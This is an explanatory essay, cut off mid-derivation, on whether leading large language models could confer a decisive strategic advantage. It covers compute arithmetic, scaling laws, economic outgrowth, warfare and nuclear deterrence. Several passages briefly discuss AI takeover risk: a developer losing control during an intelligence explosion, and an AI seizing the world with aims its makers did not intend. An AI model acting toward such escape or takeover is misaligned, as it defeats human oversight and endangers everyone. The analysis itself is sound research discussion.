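# Do large language models give a decisive strategic advantage, or do smaller task-specific networks suffice?

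## What counts as a decisive advantage, and what large and task-specific models are

Large language models are neural networks trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions, reason and use tools. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. A few companies, mostly American or Chinese, compete to build the most capable models, and officials, executives and researchers disagree about how much power the winner will have. Some expect the leader to gain an advantage that no rival can undo. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) collects several statements of this view. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. The same year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former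 OpenAI researcher, wrote that superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, "will give a decisive economic and military advantage".

Sceptics reply that leads in AI are short, and that power depends more on how people use a technology than on who had it first. They also argue that much important work, from forecasting weather to spotting vehicles from the air, doesn't need a large language model, because a far smaller network built for that one task does it well enough, or better than the large model would.

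### Decisive, lasting and temporary advantages

The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* considered what might follow if machines became far more intelligent than people. He meant technological and other advantages great enough for their holder "to achieve complete world domination". A country whose AI doubled its growth rate, or whose drones beat every neighbour's army, would not have such an advantage so long as some other power could still refuse its orders. Nuclear weapons make the advantage especially hard to achieve in practice, because a state that can destroy its attacker's cities is difficult to dominate however good the attacker's software is.

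Because the definition counts "other" advantages as well as technological ones, the holder's starting position matters. In an online reading group on the book, one participant suggested the American monopoly on the atomic bomb as an example. KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, found this plausible but noted that the United States was already a large fraction of the world and that a small group would have struggled to do the same. By that reasoning, a superpower needs a smaller lead in AI than a start-up does. The date matters too. The EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough now.

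An advantage that falls short of decisive can be lasting or temporary. A lasting advantage is a lead, in one or more fields, that rivals cannot close for many years but that leaves them independent. For example, the Dutch company ASML has long been the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. This gives ASML and the governments that can restrict its exports considerable leverage, without letting anyone dominate the world. A temporary advantage is a lead that rivals close within months or a few years, though its holder may earn money or win a battle in the meantime.

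The difference matters for policy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that only a decisive advantage gives an AI race a finishing line; nobody speaks of a race for GDP. Without such an advantage, losing is much less frightening, because the winner cannot dominate all the other nations together, and they may catch up. Yet public arguments often move from one kind of advantage to another. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that a "temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". This claim needs separate evidence for the temporary lead, the durable advantage, and the mechanism that would turn one into the other.

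### Four questions

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) breaks the strongest version of the claim, which it calls the dominance doctrine, into steps. First, AI systems take over AI research, so that even a small lead begins to grow by itself. The leader then uses its AI to develop new weapons and industrial capacity. Finally, it uses or threatens force to shut down its rivals' programmes. Proponents of what the paper calls the replacement doctrine expect AI to do much of the work that humans do now, faster and more cheaply, but they do not expect it to produce military technology that would let one actor prevail over all the others. Any of the steps could fail while the others held, so it helps to ask four questions separately.

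Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the gap to the nearest rival, and the absolute quality of the best model is a poor guide to that gap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it plausible that very advanced AI would overwhelm an opponent equipped with today's systems but fail to overwhelm one only slightly behind.

The usual measure of how long an advantage lasts is the lag, the time between a leading model reaching some level of capability and a follower reaching it. In an investor presentation that Amadori and colleagues quote, Anthropic made a testable prediction that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up later.

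Whether an advantage is decisive depends partly on whether its holder can turn it into power. A better model gives its holder no power until someone connects it to factories, laboratories, weapons or markets. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale suggests asking of any proposed route to domination which actors could take it, what materials it requires, how long they would need to control the AI, and how others could counter it. The answers differ greatly by route. For example, nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium, biological weapons require a laboratory, and cyberweapons require only a computer.

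Can a narrower model do the same job? If a small vision network guides a drone as well as a larger model would, a country can lead the world in language models without leading in drones. Writers on the dominance side have mostly given this question less attention than the other three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow in passing that specific capabilities, not just general ones, might be necessary or sufficient for a decisive advantage.

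### How developers make and run a language model

A neural network is a long sequence of simple calculations, mostly multiplications and additions. It multiplies its inputs by numbers called parameters, or weights. These start out close to random, and training adjusts them a little at a time until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones.

Puscas's *Large Language Models and International Security*, a primer from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes two stages in building a language model. Software first breaks text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. During pre-training, the network is then trained on collections of text, some containing tens of trillions of tokens, and learns to estimate which token is likely to come next. Nobody has to label the data, because the text itself contains the right answer. The resulting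 base model has broad abilities, but it may state falsehoods or reproduce abuse from its training data.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, or to fit it to a field such as law. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and the training process strengthens whatever earned a high score. These later stages can change what a model can do without adding parameters. The Paris company Mistral gave its Large 4 model three more weeks of reinforcement learning in October 2026, and by Mistral's own figures the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, rose from 28% to 41%. In distillation, developers train one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one.

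Running a finished model is called inference. The parameters stay fixed, and the model produces one token at a time, repeating its calculations for each. A company can keep the parameters on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish them. Models with published parameters are called open-weight models, and anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and fine-tune them. Open-weight models are not always open source. Mistral published the weights of Large 4 on October 29, 2026, and news.at's *Mistral Large 4* explains that companies may adapt the model and use it commercially but need a separate licence to sell it as a service.

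A scaffold is the ordinary software around a model. In a programming assistant, for example, the model proposes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the result as new text, and this repeats until the tests pass. The scaffold may also divide a large job among several copies of the model or reject answers that fail a check. People who compare "models" are often comparing each model together with its scaffold, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the result.

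### Three things that pass for a "small, specialised model"

A task-specific network, in the strict sense, takes one kind of input and gives one kind of output. A vehicle detector receives an image and returns a set of labelled boxes. A weather network receives the present state of the atmosphere and returns a later one. Neither handles language, so neither can take a written instruction, and moving either one to a new task means training it again. Task-specific networks can be very small. A detector with 3 million parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 6 megabytes. That suits edge hardware, such as the computer aboard a drone or a camera, which has tight limits on weight, power and memory. Some task-specific networks are much bigger, and all of them need suitable data, which may be harder to get than the computing power.

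A small language model is general, unlike a task-specific network. It reads and writes text as larger models do, but has few enough parameters to run on modest hardware; about 10 billion is a reasonable upper limit. Mistral (2025), for example, released models of 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning can make such a model good at one job. If its developers distilled it from a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of its day, its success depends partly on someone having built the large model first.

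Even a tool that only reviews contracts or looks for security flaws may consist of a frontier model inside a specialised scaffold. If it performs well, that is evidence for the value of large models. Engineers also combine the two types, for instance by letting a large language model call a task-specific network as a tool.

The field's terms add to the confusion because "task-specific" and "small" don't reliably indicate a model's size. Puscas follows common usage in describing foundation models (broadly trained models meant for adaptation) as the basis for "task-specific models", but a model adapted this way can be as large as the original. Mistral Small 4 has 119 billion parameters, according to Mistral.

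### Memory and computation

A model's parameters take up memory equal to the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. Developers commonly train at 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter and then compress the result to 8 or 4 bits, which loses some accuracy. A model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 gigabytes (GB) at 16 bits and 4 GB at 4 bits, which a good laptop can hold. A model with 1 trillion parameters takes about 1,000 GB at 8 bits. These figures are minimums, because the machine also needs working memory, which increases with the length of the text the model is processing.

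Computation follows a different rule. To process one token, a standard model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations per parameter. Training has to work out as well how each parameter should change, which takes roughly 4 more. Hence the usual approximation for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP):

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

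Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. A processor that sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second would need 57 years to do this, and a thousand of them would need about three weeks. Inference takes 2 operations per parameter per token, so the model would have to process 45 trillion tokens in use before inference had taken as much compute as training.

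Both rules assume that every parameter works on every token. That isn't true of many of the largest models, which use a design called a mixture of experts. According to news.at, Mistral Large 4 has 128 specialised subnetworks, called experts, but uses only four of them, plus one shared expert, at each step. A small routing component picks the four anew for each token. CodeReport Global's *Mistral Large 4 Setup* (2026) gives a total of about 1.05 trillion parameters, of which roughly 49 billion are active per token, or 52 billion including the layers that convert text into numbers and back.

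Computation depends on the active parameters. Large 4 needs about 98 billion operations per token, where a standard model of equal size would need 2.1 trillion. For training on 15 trillion tokens, a figure chosen only for comparison, the formula gives about 4 × 10^24 FLOP with 49 billion active parameters and more than twenty times as much with all 1.05 trillion. All the experts must still be kept in fast memory, because the next token may use different ones and fetching them from a disk each time would make the model very slow.

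| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Memory at 4 bits | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | 4 GB | 16 billion |
| Mistral Small 4 | 119 billion | 6 billion | 60 GB | 12 billion |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 338 GB | 82 billion |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1,050 billion | 49 billion | 525 GB | 98 billion |

Mistral Small 4 does less arithmetic per token than the 8-billion-parameter model but needs about fifteen times as much memory. Memory may rule it out for a drone or a phone, even though the processor could run it fast enough.

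Real files are somewhat larger than the simple product. Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*, gives about 610 GB for the official 4-bit version, against 525 GB in the table. The difference probably arises because compressed formats store extra scaling factors and keep some layers at higher precision. He reports that Mistral specifies four Nvidia B200 or B300 data-centre processors to run the model, and that an Apple desktop with 512 GB of memory cannot hold it. Outside developers have compressed the model to 233 GB, but no public measurement shows how much ability it loses.

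Mistral trained the same model on 3,800 processors, and Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that training took roughly two months. An organisation that cannot assemble such a cluster can still download the weights and run them on four processors.

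## How a lead in AI could become decisive, and the objections

A follower that can download a rival's model a few months after its release isn't far behind. Those who expect a decisive advantage think followers will fall further behind once AI systems can do AI research. A company whose system did most of its researchers' work could run thousands of copies day and night, and the better systems they built would speed up the work again. A head start of a few months might then become a gap too large for anyone else to close in time.

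Leopold Aschenbrenner made this case in *Situational Awareness* (2024), writing that during a rapid acceleration "a lead of mere months could be decisive" (quoted by Amadori and colleagues). In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang compare a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The conclusion depends on every step of the argument, and critics have disputed each one.

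### From a lead in months to a gap in capability

Nobody knows how much automation would speed up AI research. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, relies on estimates by Eth and Davidson that better software currently doubles what a given amount of hardware can do about every six months. Automating the research might make this three to six times faster, with a doubling every one or two months. A shortage of chips or electricity could slow progress, and so could diminishing returns, if each improvement takes more work to find than the last.

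The effect on a lead is easy to calculate. If capability doubles every d months, a developer who is L months ahead is ahead by a factor of

2^(L/d)

A four-month lead is a factor of 2 when capability doubles every four months and a factor of 16 when it doubles every month.

| Lead | Doubling every 6 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
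| 4 months | 1.6 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 12 months | 4 | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |

Each row of the table keeps the lead in months fixed while everything else speeds up. This is a large assumption. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo tried to defend it but later changed his mind.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, assumed that AI would transform the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster and with many projects taking part. He thought a country 30 years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could have conquered the world, so a lead of four months to three years would be enough in the faster transformation. He argued that the leader would not need to out-innovate the rest of the world combined, which some people had thought impossible, because it would have all the published ideas plus its own secret ones, while each rival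 would have the published ideas plus a smaller secret stock. He put the chance that some project would become able to take over the world at 30% or more.

Daniel Kokotajlo explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If capability doubles every four months, a leader four months ahead is twice as capable as the follower. If published research then speeds everyone up until capability doubles every month, the leader is still twice as capable, but the follower needs only one month, instead of four, to reach the leader's current level.

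Kokotajlo imagined two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. If each accelerates under its own engine, the distance between them grows but they stay three seconds apart. If a strong tailwind supplies 90% of the acceleration for both, the gap in seconds becomes much smaller. A factor of 16 therefore requires that most of the leader's progress come from its own unpublished work. Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong. He still thought that a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research when the acceleration began would probably get far enough ahead, but he gave no calculation for that figure.

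Even a real factor of 16 might be too small, because no single step in capability has to be decisive. In an example from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, a country would need AI at level 30 for a decisive advantage while its competitors were still at level 15. If each level doubles capability, a country with a four-month lead would have to double its capability about every eight days to be 15 levels ahead.

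An intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI quickly builds the next, might conceivably be that fast. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a developer moving at such speed is more likely to lose control of its own systems. In that case, no government or company has the advantage. This is a good reason for a government not to race, but a weaker reason to think that nobody will dominate, because the AI itself might. In 2019, Kokotajlo was less worried about a human group seizing the world than about an AI doing so with aims its makers hadn't intended.

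Sytsma used a mathematical model to study when a head start in AI fades and when it compounds. The model tracks the gaps between a leading and a following economy in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and their hardware. The leader gets a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, which then fades unless feedback sustains it. In 4,000 runs with widely varied assumptions, about a fifth tended back towards parity, while in about half the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In 96% of those extreme cases, the technology gap fed its own growth.

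These shares are not probabilities. Sytsma drew the strength of that self-reinforcement at random from a range of −0.30 to 0.50, so about five runs in eight had some of it simply because of the range he chose. To set the top of the range, he assumed that a quarter of the leader's extra software progress would not reach rivals, which is much of what the critics dispute.

### Stealing the lead

Leading developers can't at present stop a determined state from stealing their models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale in which only the top level would stop a well-resourced state's highest-priority operations. Most observers put AI companies at level 2 or 3, and no fix would raise them to level 4 or 5 within a few months. A thief who takes the newest weights immediately has the same model as the leader, however fast the field is moving. The thief still needs enough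 hardware to run the model on the leader's scale, and people able to improve it.

Rivals can also catch up without stealing anything, by distilling a model through its public interface or by reading what its maker says about it. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) cites the example of OpenAI's o1 announcement, in which a graph showing that the model did better with more inference compute made similar systems much easier for others to build.

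Kokotajlo answered that spies would not work 10 to 100 times faster just because researchers did. The Soviet Union had agents inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. But the comparison makes an AI lead look safer from spying than it would be, because Soviet engineers had to produce plutonium as well as learn the design, while stolen model weights run as soon as someone loads them onto suitable processors.

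A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* had a better reply to the objection that rivals could steal the leader's secrets. Once AI systems do all the research, no human holds the important secrets, so a foreign agency has nobody to recruit. A leader with better AI would also be harder to hack. This would protect the later part of a lead. In the months before AI systems take over the research, staff would still have access, and a thief could take the model that starts the acceleration.

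### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A factor of 16 describes the AI systems and is a poor guide to what their owner can do with them, because the slowest step that AI doesn't speed up soon limits the whole project. Suppose a missile takes three years to design and two years to build and test. AI that designs 16 times faster cuts the design work to about ten weeks, but the whole project still takes almost two years and three months, so it goes only 2.3 times faster.

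Forethought, a research organisation, examines a peaceful route from capability to power, in which the leading country simply outgrows all the others. Two economies that grow at the same steady percentage keep the same ratio for ever. Forethought argues that this would change once AI and robots could do all kinds of work, because a country could then turn output into more labour and the labour into more output. Larger economies would grow faster. Its equation for output at time t is

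Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

where Y0 is the starting output and k sets the speed. Take k = 1 and two isolated economies that start at 2 and 1. When t is 0.45, the larger has reached 20 and the smaller 1.8. When t is 0.495, they have reached 200 and 2. Output becomes infinite at 0.5, so the equation can hold only for a while, and Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect such an acceleration at all.

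Trade weakens the argument considerably. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If the other three quarters traded freely among themselves, they would be the larger economy and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output at the start. The United States and its allies together already have that much, and Forethought thinks a lead in AI could take the United States past half on its own, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) makes a similar comparison, with the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest.

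No country makes everything it needs, and if the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows about chip-making machines. Forethought replies that the damage might not last. If output everywhere fell to a third of its previous level, a country that had produced more than half of the world's output would still do so, and an economy that doubled every year would soon recover.

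Forethought is less confident about diffusion, the spread of technology from leader to followers. Cheap AI thinking is most valuable when combined with factories, workers and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to foreign manufacturers, such as those in Germany. The resulting robots would be in Germany and would build the next generation there. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban some of its own companies' most profitable sales. Forethought can imagine this happening if a small group seized power, or if a bloc of allies extended today's controls on chip exports to keep authoritarian countries behind. It tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to block diffusion.

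A single company would find it even harder. In Forethought's example, a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of machines and buildings and has nine months before competitors catch up. To overtake the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion, the company must double its capital every month for those nine months. Forethought estimates that capital would double once a year just after human-level AI, though it later added that more advanced systems might make doubling much faster.

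### Winning a war

Growth takes time, so many versions of the argument focus on weapons instead. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025), a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, grants that an artificial general intelligence would plan better than human officers and act much faster, but doubts that either advantage would bring easy victories. He leaves it to others to judge whether anyone will soon build such a system.

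Good planning has limited value because enemies learn to be unpredictable. Germany defeated France in 1940 with a plan that could have ended in the encirclement of German forces if the French and British generals had recognised it sooner. Even a perfect planner could only have found the best gamble available. Similarly, AI might find the way to attack dispersed, well-hidden troops with the fewest losses, but if those troops give up ground to gain time, a great many lives and machines would still be lost. Weisiger sees more scope for AI in cyberwar, but even there an attacker has no reliable way into a computer that is disconnected from all networks.

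Speed might matter more, for example in swarms of drones that overwhelm a local defence. But in Ukraine each improvement in drones has led to new jamming equipment, and to simple netting. An army built around AI would constantly lose equipment, because the enemy would mainly target whatever worked well, and it could fight only as fast as its factories replaced the losses. Victory on the battlefield might also not be enough. The United States had ample force in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted.

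The proponents' best answer is Aschenbrenner's forecast of billions of drones, and of robot factories making thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. If he is right, the leader would have a large advantage in resupply, and past wars between human-run industries would be a poor guide. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that this will happen soon, because robotics has advanced comparatively slowly.

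### Could AI neutralise nuclear weapons?

In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, Rodriguez (2026) interviewed two analysts who have studied whether AI could make domination possible despite nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy works at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Lalwani was a director for technology and national security at the White House.

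Nuclear deterrence depends on the second strike, a state's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. As long as a state has this ability, relative strength matters less than resolve. By Winter-Levy's figure, the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States still cannot dictate to Russia on anything the Russians care about enough. To remove a state's second strike, an attacker would have to destroy all its weapons before launch, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or shoot down whatever was launched.

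Missile submarines are especially hard to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. Machine learning might help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors, underwater drones and satellite images of wakes. Winter-Levy doubts that this would work well enough. The oceans cover tens of millions of square miles, and the defender can jam sensors or play recordings of submarines from decoys. The attacker must also find every submarine at the same moment, since one that escapes may carry 200 warheads.

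He doesn't rule out a brief opportunity. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow straits. Lalwani adds that a very fast acceleration in AI "could really change the calculus". But she asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the location of every Chinese weapon with complete certainty.

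Pimpale (2026) disagrees in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. He thinks second-strike forces have survived because destroying them costs too much, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. A country leading in AI could then afford radar and laser-scanning satellites to detect submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads. By his estimate, a disarming strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of tens of millions, and he fears that political leaders might accept that toll.

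The arithmetic is less favourable than he suggests. In his illustration, an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million, so defence is hopeless. He then supposes that AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000, a hundredfold fall. The tenfold fall he forecasts would cut it to $1 million, the same as the missile.

Pimpale also gives the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend roughly half to two thirds of their money on research, administration and sales. If AI did all of that work for free, the companies' costs would fall to between a third and a half of their current level. To reach a tenth, the cost of making and launching the rockets would also have to fall by at least two thirds. Pimpale replies that component prices include a lot of engineering labour too. For example, a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost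 over $100,000 but contain parts worth a few thousand.

Such a programme would take years. The United States plans to launch the first of its radar satellites in 2028, and a rival would see the rest going up and could respond by building more submarines and mobile launchers. Pimpale argues that the leader could counter each new launcher for less than the rival had paid for it. That may be true, but the leader would have to keep its cost advantage until the whole system was ready, which would require a far longer lead than the few months Aschenbrenner had in mind.

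AI could also help the side that is hiding its weapons. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts the fear of a disarming strike with Edward Geist's view that AI will make military deception more effective, leaving attackers less certain of what they see. But deterrence can weaken even if no state gains the ability to disarm a rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a state that only suspects its weapons are visible has reason to put them on hair-trigger alert.

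### Sabotage, and the time to respond

A government that believed the argument for decisive advantage would have a strong reason to stop a rival from building superintelligence. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect great powers to attack one another's AI data centres, with cyberattacks or even missiles, before anyone can build it. They call the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

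Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that sabotage could keep a lead from growing large, since a well-resourced attacker could halt work in a data centre almost at once. But they doubt the stand-off would last, because algorithms and chips would keep improving elsewhere. Eventually a developer could surpass the earlier leading systems without a giant data centre that rivals could target. The leader might also make its computers so secure that only missiles could stop the work. A government that misjudged what a rival was doing at a site could then start a nuclear war.

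The follower may have little time to act. Sytsma tested a policy in which the follower waits until the leader's income is five times its own, then cuts off the leader's chips and supply chains and slows its construction of new infrastructure. In runs where the technology gap fed its own growth, even the strongest version of this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in only about 12% of cases, or about 25% if the follower began much earlier. Where the lead came only from reinvested income and learning through use, the same policy worked in 93% of cases. The model covers only economic competition, so it cannot show whether a military strike would do better.

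### What the argument implies for present language models

All these writers have in mind systems far more capable than present language models. Aschenbrenner writes about superintelligence, as do Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. Forethought's growth argument depends on machines that replace manual as well as office work. Pimpale's argument depends on AI that can do most of an aerospace engineer's job, and he regards AI assistance as fairly mature in software but much less so in other kinds of engineering. Weisiger notes that today's systems still make unexpected, basic errors of reasoning, which a motivated enemy would look for and exploit.

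The company with the best language model today therefore has no decisive advantage, but it may have a head start towards one. The value of that head start depends on how far ahead the company is when AI begins to do most of the research, and on how much of its later progress it can keep to itself. If competitors were only a month behind by then, even monthly doublings would put the company ahead by only a factor of 2. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that researchers still move between leading laboratories and countries, and that many frontier models are open-weight. If that remains true, most of the acceleration would reach everyone.

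Task-specific networks could not start this process, because a network that recognises vehicles cannot do research. They could still be among its most important products. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect general systems to affect the military balance partly by speeding up work on narrow military AI, such as networks that steer drones or detect submarines. But human engineers already build such networks, and Weisiger thinks many of the military benefits of speed will arrive well before artificial general intelligence. A country could gain those benefits without leading in language models.

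## Whether a lead in computing power lasts: two mathematical models

A company might also stay ahead just by spending more on computing power than anyone else, without secrets or self-improving AI. Researchers at MIT FutureTech have published two mathematical models of how long such a lead would matter. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that the leader's advantage grows for a few years and then fades, even if the gap in spending keeps widening. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping group, adds that this depends on the measure used, because the same two AI models can converge on one measure and diverge forever on another.

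### Diminishing returns

A language model's loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. No model can reach 0 on ordinary text, because the writer could often have chosen another word.

Loss falls in a regular way as training compute rises, and researchers call the fitted curves scaling laws. Gundlach and colleagues use one based on Chinchilla, a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues. For a model trained with C operations,

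L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute can reduce the loss below 1.7. The avoidable loss, the part above 1.7, is 0.85 for a model trained with 10^20 FLOP. Halving it takes about 88 times as much compute (2^(1/0.155)) and lowers the loss by 0.42. A second halving requires multiplying compute by 88 again and lowers the loss by only 0.21.

### A growing budget against a fixed one

The model compares two developers who each start with $1,000, enough for about 10^20 FLOP. One spends $1,000 on training every year, while the leader multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year. The training compute of the largest models grew fivefold a year from 2010 to 2022, and Gundlach and colleagues divided that growth by the yearly improvement in hardware to get 3.57.

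Both developers benefit from better chips, which give 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year, and from better algorithms, which make each operation worth 2.8 times as much. The fixed-budget developer's effective compute therefore grows 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92 times a year, and the leader's grows 14 times. After t years the gap in loss between them is

gap(t) = 0.85 × [3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)]

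At first the leader's loss falls faster and the gap opens. Later the leader has little avoidable loss left to remove, while the other developer still has plenty. The gap is widest when both losses are falling at the same speed. Setting the derivative to zero gives the time of the peak:

t = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (0.155 × ln 3.57) = 0.658 / 0.197 ≈ 3.3 years

| Year | Leader's yearly budget | Loss on a fixed $1,000 | Leader's loss | Gap |
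|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 2 | $13,000 | 2.26 | 2.08 | 0.18 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 2.12 | 1.92 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 1.99 | 1.81 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |

By year 10 the leader is spending 340,000 times as much as the other developer, but the gap is less than half its peak size.

It is hard to say whether 0.09 is a small gap. This gap means the leader's model gives the right token a probability about 9% higher on geometric average, compared with 22% at the peak. Gundlach and colleagues also calculate how much text an ideal observer, who can see both models' probabilities, would need to pick the better model with a 5% chance of error. Their formula gives about 13 tokens at the peak and 30 in year 10. They take this increase as a sign of convergence, but 30 tokens is only a sentence or two.

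Measured in time, the fixed-budget developer never catches up. The logarithm of its effective compute grows at about 52% of the leader's rate, so in year 10 it reaches the level the leader had in year 5.2. It is then 4.8 years behind, compared with 1.6 years when the gap in loss was largest. The gap in loss shrinks only because each extra year of progress reduces loss by less. If each year of progress were worth as much as the last in money or military strength, the leader's advantage would be growing.

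### Buying access instead of training

Most people who use a language model never train one, so Gundlach and colleagues also model a user with a fixed inference budget of one cent per million tokens. They assume that inference prices fall ninefold a year, the slowest of several estimates, and that the effective size of the model the user can run grows by the same factor. Under the Chinchilla rules, developers should increase parameters and training tokens together, so a model 9 times larger represents 81 times the training compute. With better algorithms included, the user's effective compute grows about 227-fold a year, compared with 14-fold for the leader, so the user soon has access to the best model available.

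This result assumes that someone sells or publishes the large model, or a smaller one distilled from it. A leader that kept its best system to itself would stop the convergence for everyone who relied on buying it.

Gundlach and colleagues present data that fit this difference between users and developers. Using scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, they compared the best model overall with the best one priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens. The two models' scores had converged remarkably. To compare models by training compute, they had to use parameter counts as a rough proxy, and developers disclose these only for open models. They call this second result inconclusive and say that the gap looks constant or perhaps growing.

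Even the convergence on price is less informative than it looks, because no model can score above 100% on MMLU-Pro. Once the best models score close to 100%, the gap between them and cheaper models can only narrow. Gundlach and colleagues had already noticed that the leader's advantage lasts longer if a task needs two or five correct answers in a row instead of one. Their follow-up paper develops this observation into a general theory.

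### Meek and mighty measures

Fogelson and colleagues consider any measure of performance, P(C), that changes smoothly with effective compute and never falls as compute rises. Suppose that two developers start from the same compute C0, and that their effective compute then grows by factors of a and b a year, with b larger than a and both larger than 1. The measure is meek if, for every such pair and every starting point,

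P(b^t × C0) − P(a^t × C0) → 0 as t grows

Otherwise the measure is mighty, and the gap either settles at some permanent size or keeps growing.

Their first theorem is that every measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers approach that limit, though one does so more slowly. Loss is also meek, since it cannot fall below 1.7.

A measure with no upper limit can also be meek, but only if it grows more slowly than ln ln C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. (The theorem applies only if the measure's slope against ln ln C eventually only rises or only falls.) This boundary follows from the growth rates above. Each year, ln C rises by 2.64 for the leader and 1.37 for the fixed-budget developer, so the ratio of their ln C values approaches 1.93. The difference between their ln ln C values therefore approaches ln 1.93, or 0.66, and a measure that grew exactly like ln ln C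 would settle at a permanent gap.

Hardly anything grows that slowly. A developer at 10^20 FLOP would have to reach 10^40 FLOP to raise ln ln C by 0.69. In practice, almost any unlimited measure on which people can see progress is mighty.

Chess has a meek measure, win rate against a fixed opponent, and one that can be mighty, a player's strength. In the Bradley-Terry system, which underlies chess ratings, a player of strength x beats one of strength y with probability x/(x + y). Suppose that a world champion has a strength of 1, a phone program 1,000 and a data-centre program 1,000,000, and that there are no draws. The phone program beats the champion 99.9% of the time and the data-centre program does so 99.9999% of the time, so the phone is enough for anyone who only wants to beat the champion. But when the two programs play each other, the data-centre program wins 99.9% of the games.

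### Why a small drop in errors can double the length of a task

The same thing happens with long pieces of work. Suppose a task has n steps, that the model gets each step wrong with probability ε, and that one mistake ruins the whole task. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is (1 − ε)^n. Setting this equal to a required success rate q and solving for n gives

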